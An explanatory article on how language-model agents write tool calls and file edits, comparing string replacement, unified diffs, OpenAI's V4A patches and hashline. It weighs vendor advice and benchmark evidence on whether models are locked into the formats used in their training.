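# Lock-in to the tool-call and code-edit formats used in agent training

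## How a language model calls tools and edits files

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running a command, searching the web or changing a file. The model itself only writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short passage that names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Coding agents do much of their work by changing files, so they need an edit format, a convention for writing changes as text.

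Many formats would work for file edits and for tool calls in general. A developer that trains a model to act as an agent has to choose some, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish formats they used in training and advise users to keep them. Training on particular formats can lead to format lock-in, in which a model performs worse or costs more to run with an equivalent format because it was trained on another. People who build agents disagree about how common lock-in is and what causes it, and the answers depend on details of what a model reads and writes when it uses a tool.

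### One tool call, from schema to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the time limit for saving from 30 seconds to 60 in `client.py`, a seven-line Python file.

```python
def load(path):
    timeout = 30
    return fetch(path, timeout)

def save(path, data):
    timeout = 30
    return send(path, data, timeout)
```

The harness first has to tell the model which tools exist. It does this with tool schemas, each of which declares one tool's name, purpose and arguments. Developers usually write them in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. A schema for a simple editing tool might look like this:

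```json
{
  "name": "replace_text",
  "description": "Replace one passage of a file with another.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "old_text": {"type": "string"},
      "new_text": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"]
  }
}
```

The provider may convert the JSON to another format before it reaches the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company inserts the definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the top of a prompt) in a syntax the model was trained on. The result can be inspected for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released publicly. In the sample prompt that OpenAI published with harmony, its formatting library for these models, each tool is a type declaration in the style of the programming language TypeScript,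 with the descriptions turned into comments. The schema therefore reaches the model as text in the prompt, and the user pays for it like any other text.

Next the model writes. It produces one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each time drawing from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. If the text so far makes a tool call likely, out comes a special marker, then the tool's name, the arguments and a closing marker. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling": one stream of text carries both the prose and the commands, and only the markers separate them. Without its markers, the call for the time limit might be:

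```json
{
  "path": "client.py",
  "old_text": "    timeout = 30",
  "new_text": "    timeout = 60"
}
```

The harness parses this text by finding the markers, reading the tool's name and converting the arguments back into data. It then validates the call by checking that the tool exists, that all required arguments are present and that the schema allows every argument given. If a check fails, the harness doesn't run the call. The model gets an error message instead of a result and usually tries again.

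The call above passes validation but fails because the old text occurs on both line 2 and line 6, so it is ambiguous which limit to change. The harness returns an error about two matches. The model then writes a second call whose old text starts one line earlier, at `def save(path, data):`, and therefore matches only once. The harness changes the file and returns a short confirmation.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a loop. The application sends a request with the user's message and the tools. The response includes a flag showing that the model stopped to use a tool. The application runs the tool and sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's response and the tool's result. This repeats until the model stops for some other reason. The model never runs anything itself, so a failed call adds another round trip and leaves a mistake in the transcript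 that the model continues from.

Constrained decoding prevents format errors by blocking, during generation, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. Some providers offer it as "strict mode". It would not have prevented the error with the two matching lines, because the failed call and the successful one both fit the schema.

### What training adds

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in general text, including a great deal of code. It learns to use tools mostly in the later stages, called post-training. Two post-training methods are relevant to tool use.

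Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate finished examples, which for an agent are transcripts of tasks done well. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, write the procedure out for code editing. Each example $j$ has an instruction $I_j$, the source code $C_j$ and the correct edit $E_j$ in some chosen format. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ to minimise

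$$\sum_{j} \mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{M}_{\theta}(I_j, C_j),\, E_j\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to each token of $E_j$. The loss compares tokens and not files. An edit that would yield exactly the right file, but in some other format, earns no credit for that.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a working harness, a check such as a test suite scores the result, and training makes the high-scoring transcripts more probable. The model can only practise with the tools that the training harness offers, even though in principle any edit that gets the file right should earn the reward, whatever its format.

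Developers disclose some of the formats and tools they use in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training by reinforcement learning that taught the models to use a web browser, a Python environment and any functions a developer defines, all within a single format called harmony. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without that format. Anthropic reports that it optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs that used the exact names and arguments of its published tools. In its guide to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, OpenAI released the program it used in training to apply the model's edits.

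These disclosures concern two layers. The outer layer consists of the markers and message layout around every call. These are fixed for a given model, and the provider's software handles them for most users, so there is rarely a choice to make. The inner layer consists of the tools' names and arguments, which the harness builder chooses. Lock-in is a practical question at this inner layer, where the builder can keep the trained format (the schema or edit format that the model used in post-training) or substitute another.

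A model could come to depend on the format it was trained with because tasks vary between training episodes while the harness may not. The editing tool may keep the same name, arguments, error messages and tolerance for small mistakes throughout. As long as it does, a model that works out each call from the schema in the prompt gets the same reward as one that has memorised what an edit looks like, so training does not favour reading the schema over memorisation, and the difference would show only if the tools changed.

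Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts several alternative argument names and silently drops unexpected ones, as Ronacher found from its program code. He hypothesizes that if reinforcement learning took place in a harness like that, a slightly malformed call would still complete the task and earn the reward, so the model would have little pressure to avoid such calls. This is unconfirmed, since Anthropic does not publish its training environments. Not every developer holds the tools constant during training. The "arbitrary functions" in the gpt-oss model card suggest at least some variety in the schemas, though the card does not give the amount.

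### Four ways to write down an edit

Cheng and colleagues define an edit format as a pair of functions. $\mathrm{Diff}$ takes the old code $C$ and the new code $C'$ and produces a written edit; $\mathrm{Patch}$ takes the old code and the written edit and rebuilds the new code. The pair has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{Patch}\left(C,\ \mathrm{Diff}(C, C')\right) = C'.$$

In whole-file rewriting, the simplest case, the model writes out the entire new file, so the edit cannot land in the wrong place. But changing one digit in a thousand-line file then means writing a thousand lines, which is slow and expensive, and the model may accidentally change any line it copies. String replacement, unified diffs and V4A patches avoid most of this writing by including only the text in and around the change. They must also specify where the change goes, and most of the errors that can occur with these formats occur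 in that step.

**String replacement** locates a change by quoting the old text. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* is the standard example. Its replacement command takes a path, the old string and the new string, and for the time limit in `client.py` the arguments would be as follows (`\n` stands for a line break):

```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "client.py",
  "old_str": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 30",
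  "new_str": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 60"
}
```

The old string has to match the file exactly, down to spaces and indentation. If the model writes a tab where the file has four spaces, the text is not found. If it quotes too little, as in the first attempt at the edit, there are several matches. Anthropic tells developers to refuse the edit in both cases and to return an error; for several matches, the sample message gives their number and asks for more context. A developer who uses this tool supplies no schema, because Anthropic has built the schema into the model. (The tool still adds 974 tokens to the prompt on recent Claude models, so some description of it presumably goes in all the same.)

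**The unified diff** is much older than language models. Programmers know it as the default output of `git diff`, the command that displays changes in the version-control system Git. The makers of the coding tool Aider recommended it for GPT-4 Turbo partly on those grounds: in their post *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, they argued that a model edits better in a format that is familiar and simple. The same edit becomes:

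```diff
--- a/client.py
+++ b/client.py
@@ -3,5 +3,5 @@
     return fetch(path, timeout)
 
 def save(path, data):
-    timeout = 30
+    timeout = 60
     return send(path, data, timeout)
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and a leading space marks an unchanged line of context. The whole block is called a hunk. Its header gives the starting line and length for the old file, then for the new one. Here the hunk starts at line 3 and covers five lines in both files. The model has to write these numbers before it writes the lines they describe.

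The effect of a wrong line number depends on the program that applies the diff. Suppose the header began with `-2,5`, one line too early. A program that used only the numbers would overwrite line 5, deleting `def save(path, data):` and leaving the old limit in place below it. Cheng and colleagues used this kind of program in their experiments, and models they fine-tuned on unified diffs scored far below models fine-tuned to rewrite the whole file. Printing line numbers next to the source code helped, but most of the gap remained. A program can instead ignore the header and search for the context lines. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for how well models handle diffs, did this whenever the context lines were enough to identify the location, which was the case for more than 99% of its edits.

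**The V4A patch** is OpenAI's own format, and its models write it for a tool named `apply_patch`. It borrows the plus and minus signs of the unified diff and drops the numbers:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: client.py
@@ def save(path, data):
-    timeout = 30
+    timeout = 60
     return send(path, data, timeout)
*** End Patch
```

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* gives the full grammar. A patch consists of a begin line, at least one hunk and an end line. Each hunk adds, deletes or updates one named file. An update may first move the file to a new path. Next come lines that start with a plus, a minus or a space, mixed with lines that start with `@@`, and then an optional end-of-file marker. Any text after `@@` serves as an anchor, typically the first line of a class or function. The grammar has no place for line numbers. The instructions in the GPT-4.1 guide specify three lines of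 context on each side of a change, and an anchor only where those lines do not identify the location. The patch above includes an anchor as an example, though context would have been enough in a file as short as `client.py`.

A V4A patch fails when its context is wrong. The program that OpenAI released with GPT-4.1 looks for the context and the removed lines together, first exactly, then ignoring spaces at the ends of lines, then ignoring indentation as well. If all three searches come up empty, it stops with an "Invalid context" error. There is a less obvious danger in the code. The program takes the first match it reaches and does not look for a second. Had the model written only the minus line and the plus line, with no anchor and no context, the program would have changed line 2, the limit for *loading*, and reported success. A misspelt anchor raises no error either; the search just carries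 on from where it was. So the same carelessness that earns an error message under string replacement can, with this program, produce a wrong file and no warning. (Other programs for applying V4A patches may be stricter.)

OpenAI has since moved part of the format out of the patch text. In the version that OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documents, each call is a create, update or delete operation with the path in a separate field, and the diff holds only the `@@` lines and the marked lines. As with Anthropic's editor, the developer supplies no schema. The harness applies the operation and reports whether it succeeded, with a message for the model if it failed. Developers who prefer to run the tool themselves can attach the grammar to it, and constrained decoding then keeps every patch well formed, though it cannot ensure that the context lines exist in the file.

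### Why should the format matter?

The replacement, the diff and the patch above all make the same change to the file. Anyone who understands the file and the request has everything needed to write any of them, so it isn't obvious why a model should do better with one format than another.

That models do is not in doubt. Glukhov and colleagues took 1,000 edits from real software projects and gave models both the old and the new version of the code, so that nothing remained to be decided except how to write the change down. Each prompt described the format and included an example. GPT-4.1 produced an edit that yielded exactly the right file 95% of the time with search-and-replace blocks, a form of string replacement, and 81% of the time with unified diffs. For the older GPT-4o the figures were 73% and 41%. The smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family went the other way, with 7% for search-and-replace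 and 50% for unified diffs, so no format was easiest for every model. (These are models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without a separate reasoning phase.)

One explanation is that each replacement stands alone, whereas a hunk header contains numbers and lengths that have to agree with the lines below it. Another is what the models had seen before. When the researchers removed the numbers from the headers, GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 69%, even though the program that applied its diffs hardly used the numbers. The researchers suggest that the numbers help a model keep its hunks in order, and that headers without them are unfamiliar to a model that learned from public diffs, most of which have them.

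GPT-4.1 also tended to default to V4A, the patch format from its post-training. When the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, the model wrote a V4A patch in more than half of the cases, and only 34% of its answers produced the right file. Adding a few lines that described the unified format raised this to 76%, so much of the initial failure came from defaulting to V4A rather than from an inability to write unified diffs.

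Describing the format to the models did not fix every failure in the experiment. In one variant, the researchers replaced the plus, minus and space with the words ADD, DEL and CON, expecting that less ambiguous markers might help weaker models. Given a description of the new notation and an example, GPT-4.1 got 8% of the edits right, GPT-4o 1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 66%. The notation was wordier than the original and the models had probably never been trained on it, so the low scores could come from the format's difficulty or its novelty.

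## The case for keeping the format a model was trained on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor (a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent) all favour letting each model keep the tools it used in post-training. Their reasons are cost and reliability, and none of them claims that a model can't use other tools.

The argument for keeping the trained format is that a model writes it so many times in post-training that it rarely gets the form of a call wrong. The model has also seen the tool's usual error messages and practised responding to each one. With an unfamiliar format, it has to rely on the description in the prompt. It may reason for longer before it writes, and the user pays for those tokens. It may also slip back into the format it knows, in which case the harness rejects the call and the model has to try again. If both formats would have produced the same file, the user has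 paid for the extra tokens without getting a better result.

The argument assumes that an unfamiliar format hurts a model's performance enough to matter, and that the format has no advantage that would make up for the loss. Proponents state the first assumption with some confidence but publish very few measurements to support it.

### How `apply_patch` became a built-in tool

OpenAI's advice was mild at first. In April 2025, *Using GPT-4.1* presented the V4A patch as "one recommended diff format, on which the model has been extensively trained". The stated aim was to save developers, especially beginners, the guesswork of designing their own. OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 wrote diffs in any format well if the prompt contained clear instructions and examples, and it named two alternatives that had high success rates in its own tests. One was the search-and-replace block used by Aider, with which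 GPT-4.1 also scored high in the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues.

At that stage, `apply_patch` was hardly a separate tool. OpenAI published the prompt behind its best GPT-4.1 score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source projects. The model had one tool, `python`, and wrote its patches inside a shell command passed to that tool. Although the model had been trained extensively on V4A, a long description explained the format from scratch and told the model to pay careful attention because the format was "unique to this task".

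The same guide includes an early measurement of the effect of staying "in distribution", OpenAI's term for giving the model text that resembles what it saw in training. Some developers had been pasting tool schemas into the prompt and writing their own parsers for the calls. OpenAI told them to pass the schemas through the API's dedicated field instead, and reported that this raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2%. Both methods deliver the same schemas, so the result concerns the outer layer of markers and message layout and doesn't show how a different edit format would affect performance. The gain was also small compared with the increase of close to 20% that the guide reports from adding three short prompt reminders about persistence, tool use and planning.

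Later in 2025, OpenAI gave `apply_patch` its own tool type. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* explains that the company post-trained GPT-5.1 on specific tools common in coding, and asks makers of coding agents to move to the new version. These developers now add `{"type": "apply_patch"}` to the list of tools instead of writing a description or schema. In OpenAI's tests, the named tool reduced the failure rate of `apply_patch` by 35%.

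The 35% reduction in patch failures is the closest thing to a measured benefit in OpenAI's guidance, but it doesn't come from comparing a trained format with an untrained one. As far as OpenAI describes them, both setups use the same patch format, V4A. They differ in that the named tool comes with OpenAI's own description and lets the model write the patch as free text. Inside a JSON argument, every line break and double quotation mark in the patch needs a backslash, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement, and fewer backslashes would probably help a model with no special training too. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate, so the reduction could be from 10 failures per hundred patches to 6.5, which users would notice, or from 1 to 0.65, which most would not.

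OpenAI's advice is much firmer for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for coding agents. It "strongly" recommends its exact implementation of `apply_patch` because it trained the model to excel at this diff format, and it says that updating a harness's tools is a major way to improve performance. Teams whose prompts and tools suit another model should expect to make larger changes, and OpenAI points them to the open-source code of Codex, its own coding agent, as the best reference. Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee's explanation on his blog: "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness."

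In practice, an "exact" match to the trained format can be fairly loose. OpenAI's sample code for GPT-5.3-Codex includes both the built-in tool and a developer-defined version with the V4A grammar attached. The developer-defined version is named `apply_patch_grammar` and returns the whole patch as one text, while the built-in tool returns separate operations. OpenAI presents both as good ways to get patches, so it seems to consider the diff text more important than the tool's name and packaging. In its recommended system prompt, OpenAI also asks the model to try `apply_patch` for single-file edits but allows other methods if that goes badly. The prompt rules the tool out for generated files and for replacements across a whole codebase, where a script is more efficient.

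The built-in tool also relies on a written description, as well as on what the model learned in training. OpenAI says it doesn't require a schema because "the model knows how to construct operation objects", but its GPT-5.1 guide mentions that the API manages the tool's description. A user posted what appears to be that description on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Responses API Patches function*. It explains V4A in full, includes the grammar and warns the model against using any other method to apply a patch. Its actions are the "Add File", "Update File" and "Delete File" of the patch text, while the developer using the API sees `create_file`, `update_file` and `delete_file`. This is one user's account, not official documentation. If it is right, the model writes an ordinary V4A patch, the API converts it into the operations the developer sees, and the model still receives a page of instructions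 for a format it was trained on. Some of the format's reliability would then come from a well-tested description, which a custom format could also have.

### Keeping other tools close to the shell

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex mainly with a terminal tool, which runs whatever shell command the model writes. Many harness builders prefer dedicated tools, such as a `list_dir` tool instead of `ls`, because a harness can check and display such calls more easily. OpenAI reports that dedicated tools generally work well, and work best when their names, arguments and output stay as close as possible to those of the underlying command.

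Its worked example is a model that keeps running Git through the terminal when the builder would prefer a separate tool. OpenAI's solution is to add a tool called `git` that accepts the same text the model would have typed, such as `git status -sb`, and a line in the prompt that forbids Git in the terminal. According to OpenAI, this completely stopped the model from using the terminal for Git. The model has to do almost nothing differently, since only the wrapper around the command has changed.

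Cursor had done something similar for an earlier Codex model. ZenML's *Optimizing Agent Harness for OpenAI Codex Models in Production* (2025), a summary of Cursor's own account, describes how the company renamed and redefined its tools to resemble shell commands. The search tool's naming, for example, came from `rg`, a popular command-line search program. Cursor made the change for all the models it offers. Even with the familiar names, Cursor had to tell the model to prefer a tool over a shell command wherever a suitable tool existed, and OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex contains the same sentence. Another of Cursor's tools reports coding errors found by automatic checkers, and the model did not call it consistently until the prompt spelled out when to do so. The summary gives no figure for the effect of the renaming. Its only number, a 30% drop in performance, comes from an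 experiment in which Cursor removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

OpenAI extends the principle to what the harness sends back. When the model makes two calls at once, the transcript should list both calls and then both results. The harness should cut long outputs to 10,000 tokens, which it can estimate by dividing the number of bytes by four. If a test run prints 100,000 bytes, or about 25,000 tokens, the harness keeps roughly the first 5,000 tokens and the last 5,000, with a short note in the middle saying how much is missing. OpenAI recommends both conventions as more in-distribution for the model. It's hard to know how much of the benefit comes from matching the training format. Cutting from the middle could make sense for any model, since the last lines of a test run often summarize what failed.

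OpenAI acknowledges that semantic search, memory and other custom tools "can work", but says they need "more tuning and experimentation". It has seen them succeed even though it hasn't necessarily trained the model on them. It suggests giving tools precise names (`semantic_search` rather than `search`) and explaining in the prompt when, why and how to use each one, with good and bad examples.

Its last suggestion is to make results from a custom search tool look different from those of `rg`, so that the model doesn't fall back into "old habits". This reverses the advice about wrappers, but the two are compatible if familiarity works by triggering learned behaviour. A `git` tool that resembles the terminal triggers the right behaviour, while a semantic search whose results resemble those of a text search may trigger the wrong one, such as a series of follow-up queries for exact strings. On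 this account, a familiar appearance helps only when the tool behaves as it did in training.

### Anthropic's dated tools

Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common jobs (memory, shell commands, text editing, and control of a desktop or a browser) and leaves the developer to run the tools. It recommends these schemas because they are "trained-in". According to Anthropic, Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with equivalent tools written by a developer. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, though it is almost the definition of format lock-in. It gives no figures for either reliability or error recovery.

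Anthropic's advice, however, applies only where a builder would otherwise write a substitute for something Anthropic already provides, such as a file editor. Anthropic also says that the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that users define themselves, such as those for company databases and internal services. No trained-in schema exists for these tools, and Anthropic doesn't discourage them.

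The text editor tool has the longest record. Each version has a date in its name, and Anthropic has tied versions to models from early on:

| Released | Version | Intended for | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | `text_editor_20241022` | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | First release |
| March 2025 | `text_editor_20250124` | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Same capabilities, optimised for the new model |
| April 2025 | `text_editor_20250429` | Claude 4 | New tool name; no more `undo_edit` command |
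| July 2025 | `text_editor_20250728` | Claude 4 and later | Fixes; optional limit on the length of a viewed file |

In documentation from October 2025, Anthropic warned that older tool versions were "not guaranteed to be backwards-compatible with newer models" and told developers always to use the version that matched their model. The editor for Claude Sonnet 3.7 differed slightly from the one for Claude 4, with a different tool name and an undo command that the Claude 4 version lacked. Anthropic didn't specify what would go wrong if a developer used the older version with the newer model. The model might make worse calls, or the API might simply refuse the requests.

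By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped the warning, though it still advised matching the tool version to the model. According to its *Tool reference*, Anthropic releases a new version when a tool's behaviour, schema or model support changes, and keeps old versions available so that existing software still works. The schemas have changed less often than the models. The July 2025 editor is still current and works with both Claude 4 and Claude Opus 5, and the shell tool has kept its January 2025 version. This slightly strengthens the case for keeping the trained format, because a harness built around these tools hasn't needed a new editor with every new model.

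The tools for controlling a desktop have been less stable. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, for which the Claude API returns an error if a request declares an earlier version of the computer-use tool. The replacement is a set of tools whose names, descriptions and schemas Anthropic fixes. Developers can switch individual tools on or off but can't rename or redescribe them. Both of those models still accept the earlier tool on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so the restriction seems to be a product decision, for which Anthropic gives no reason in the notes. It is therefore weak evidence that the models depend on the new schema and can't use the old one.

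### One harness with two edit formats

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in customers building around their tools, since a harness designed for one company's models is harder to move to another's. Cursor, by contrast, offers models from several companies and gains little from favouring one company's format. In *Continually improving our agent harness* (April 2026), Heule and Katz write that Cursor gives OpenAI's models a patch format and Anthropic's models string replacement, because those are the formats each learned in training. "Either model could use either tool", they write, but with the unfamiliar one a model uses extra reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes.

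According to Cursor, an agent can often correct a failed tool call, but the error stays in the conversation, wastes tokens and makes later decisions worse, an effect it calls "context rot". Cursor also says a failed call sometimes derails the agent completely. If this is right, even a modest rise in the error rate could matter over a session with hundreds of calls. To avoid that rise, Cursor has to maintain two editing tools.

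Cursor is unusually well placed to test the claim, since it could try both formats with both families of models. Let $e_{m,f}$ be the error rate of model $m$ with format $f$, on the same tasks. The combined penalty for unfamiliar formats is then

$$\left(e_{\text{OpenAI, replacement}} - e_{\text{OpenAI, patch}}\right) + \left(e_{\text{Claude, patch}} - e_{\text{Claude, replacement}}\right).$$

If one model is more accurate than the other overall, that difference cancels within each bracket. If patches are harder than replacements by the same amount for every model, that amount lowers the first bracket and raises the second, so it cancels in the sum. The sum therefore measures how much worse the two models do, in total, with each other's format. A clearly positive result would support Cursor's policy and be hard to explain by the difficulty of either format. A comparison within a single model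 can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from the effect of a harder one.

Heule and Katz don't publish these four numbers, or any others, for this claim, but they describe several ways Cursor could measure them. Cursor has its own benchmark, compares versions of the harness on live users, counts tokens, and tracks what share of the agent's code is still in the user's project some time later. It also sets a baseline of expected tool errors for each tool and each model. Heule and Katz have therefore probably seen data behind the claim, and it deserves more weight than the same claim from a company selling one of the models. But readers can't tell whether the penalty is 1% or 30%, or whether it has shrunk as models have improved.

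### What developers advise for newer models

OpenAI's guidance for its latest models no longer includes the argument for keeping the trained format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2* cover matters such as initiative, writing style and how much a model should test its code, but neither recommends `apply_patch` or asks developers to keep tool outputs in-distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* still lists `apply_patch` among the tools that model supports, and the code examples in the tool's documentation use GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps the newer models handle other formats better, or perhaps OpenAI no longer needs to argue for the trained format because anyone who chooses the built-in tool gets it automatically. OpenAI is stricter about the interface, since GPT-6.2 can call tools only through the newer Responses API.

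In late November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic still described its schemas as trained-in and made no exception for newer models.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models require the harmony format, but this requirement again covers the layout around tool calls, not the developer's own functions.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* (2026) describes a second version of that model, with `customtools` added to its name, for developers who offer their own tools alongside a shell. This version is better at prioritising tools such as `view_file` or `search_code`. Its existence suggests that the standard model tends to pass over custom tools in favour of the shell, much as Cursor found with Codex. OpenAI addressed this by making the tools look more like the shell and adding a line to the prompt, whereas Google supplied a different model. Google warns that the `customtools` version's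 quality may fluctuate on work that doesn't benefit from custom tools.

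## The case for choosing an edit format on its own merits

Some harness builders prefer the edit format that gives a model the fewest ways to make a mistake, even if no model has been trained on it. String replacement and V4A patches both usually require the model to copy text from the file. A format that needs no copying might suit every model better, even models trained extensively on another format.

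### Editing by line hashes

One such format is hashline, which the security researcher Can Bölük introduced in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). When the model reads a file, the harness puts a line number and a short hash in front of every line. A hash is a code computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and different text usually gives a different one. With invented hashes, the file with the two time limits would look like this:

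```
1:7c|def load(path):
2:e1|    timeout = 30
3:b8|    return fetch(path, timeout)
4:00|
5:4d|def save(path, data):
6:e1|    timeout = 30
7:92|    return send(path, data, timeout)
```

To raise the limit for saving, the model outputs a command to replace line `6:e1` and supplies the new line. The harness checks that line 6 still has the hash `e1`, then makes the change. The model can also replace a range, such as `5:4d` through `7:92`, or insert text after a given line. It never writes out the old text.

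*Hashline Edit Format*, a post about an agent library that adopted the idea, describes how Bölük computes the hash. He strips the whitespace from the line, runs a standard checksum called CRC32 and keeps the remainder after dividing the result by 256. Unrelated lines will often share one of the 256 possible hashes, and identical lines, like lines 2 and 6 above, always will, so the line number is needed to distinguish them.

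The hash guards against edits based on an outdated view of the file. Suppose a colleague adds an import at the top of `client.py` after the model has read it. Line 6 is now `def save(path, data):`, with the hash `4d`, so the harness rejects the edit and prompts the model to read the file again. With line numbers alone, the edit would have overwritten the first line of the function. The check can miss a change, since an unrelated line has about a 1 in 256 chance of having the expected hash.

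Hashline has drawbacks too. It adds a few tokens to every line the model reads. One reader in the Hacker News discussion *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* pointed out that each edit can shift all the lines below it, so the model may need to reread the file before it continues. Editing from the bottom of the file upwards avoids that problem.

### Bölük's benchmark

Bölük took random files from React, a popular JavaScript library, and introduced small bugs, such as a swapped operator, a flipped true/false value or a renamed identifier. The model received a plain description of each bug. A typical description named the file and function and asked the model to restore a missing guard clause (a check that makes a function return early). The model worked in a fresh session with tools for reading, editing and writing files, and a program compared its result with the original file. Bölük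 ran 180 tasks three times each, on 16 models, with three edit tools: an OpenAI-style patch, string replacement and hashline.

The descriptions reveal most of the solution, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can find a line and change it correctly. A model that fixes the bug in another valid way gets no credit, but that should affect all three tools about equally.

The patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 completed 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens with hashline, which Bölük attributes to the model no longer repeating failed attempts.

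Bölük writes that Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 "just don't speak the language" of OpenAI's patches, an explanation based on training. But he had only just built hashline, so it was new to them too. If Grok Code Fast 1 had practised neither format, lock-in can't explain why it did ten times better with hashline. The format's design or the quality of the instructions could. Another Hacker News reader reported that a better tool description with an example had cut edit failures from 30–50% to 1%. The result is a good reason not to give OpenAI's patch format to a model that hasn't trained on it, but it doesn't show that hashline beats a format the model has practised.

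The comparison with string replacement is closer to that test, because some of the models had probably trained on that format. Bölük reports that hashline matched or beat it for most models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, which he says is 5 points above Google's own approach. With 540 attempts per model and tool, chance can easily move a score by about 2 points, so a 5-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

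### What happened to the Codex models

The two Codex models, which OpenAI trained on `apply_patch`, provide the most informative results on lock-in. Bölük's text doesn't discuss their scores, but one reader of his results wrote on Hacker News that they were the only models to do worse with hashline. This fits the case for keeping the trained format, since these models had the most specialised training.

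The same reader added that the Codex models did better with string replacement than with patches, the opposite of what we would expect from lock-in. This result may be an artefact of the test. Codex normally uses constrained decoding to keep its patches well formed, and the reader thought Bölük was unaware of this and had tested the patches without it. The Codex models' patch scores are therefore probably too low, but it's unclear whether constrained decoding would raise them above the string replacement scores.

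A second reader counted 8 of the 16 models doing worse with hashline than with string replacement. This conflicts with the first reader's count, unless the first reader was comparing hashline with patches. If 8 is right, hashline matched or beat replacement for only half the models, not "for most" as Bölük claimed. The second reader explained the result by saying that most models are now tuned for string replacement, which is again the argument from familiarity.

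Another commenter in the discussion asked for a fourth edit tool that uses line numbers without hashes. It would use fewer tokens, and the commenter doubted that strong models get a line number wrong when it's printed beside the line. Without a comparison to that tool, it's hard to tell how much of hashline's benefit comes from the hashes and how much from the line numbers.

Readers also disagreed about how much the edit format matters in practice. One assumed that hashline prevents a failed edit 5% of the time, that a failed edit doubles the tokens spent on it, and that edits account for less than a third of all tokens. The saving is then at most 5% of a third, or 1.7%, and the reader guessed it was really below 1%. The estimate is reasonable for a model that recovers easily from a failed edit, but it leaves out models like Grok Code Fast 1, which rarely finished the task with patches, and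 any harm that errors in the transcript do to later decisions.

### Is copying the problem?

The developer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, repeated the comparison in three programming languages, with 20 small bugs per language and one attempt at each. Added up over three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-4.1 mini), the numbers of bugs fixed were:

| Language | String replacement | Hashline |
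|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Hashline did no better overall and did worse in Python. nwyin suggests that editing by line is more error-prone in Python because indentation is part of its syntax. Bölük's benchmark also gave models feedback from a language server, a program that reports errors in code, and nwyin thinks this may have affected his results. The retest is too small to be conclusive, but it makes a large general advantage for hashline less likely.

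nwyin also looked at 20 failed replacements. Only one had a whitespace error. In about eight, the model had copied the displayed line numbers into the old text, and in about eleven it had quoted text that was nowhere in the file. Bölük's complaint about string replacement is that the model has to reproduce every character perfectly, yet these models rarely made small copying mistakes. A model that misremembers a line completely might not recall its hash either, in which case hashline would reject the edit too.

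Whitespace mattered much more in production at Sweep, a company that makes a coding agent for JetBrains' code editors. *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that Sweep's string replacements failed about 13% of the time, while its tools for reading and searching failed less than 1% of the time. In 77% of the failures, the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. This was partly because Claude tends to leave spaces on blank lines and JetBrains' editors delete them when saving, so when Claude later quoted its own code, the quotation no longer matched the file. Sweep began removing the spaces from both the new code and Claude's record of what it had written, and the failure rate fell to 8%.

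These failures occurred even though Anthropic trains Claude on string replacement. Hashline would probably have avoided many of them because its hashes ignore whitespace. But Sweep fixed them with a few lines of code and kept using string replacement.

### Search-and-replace against unified diffs

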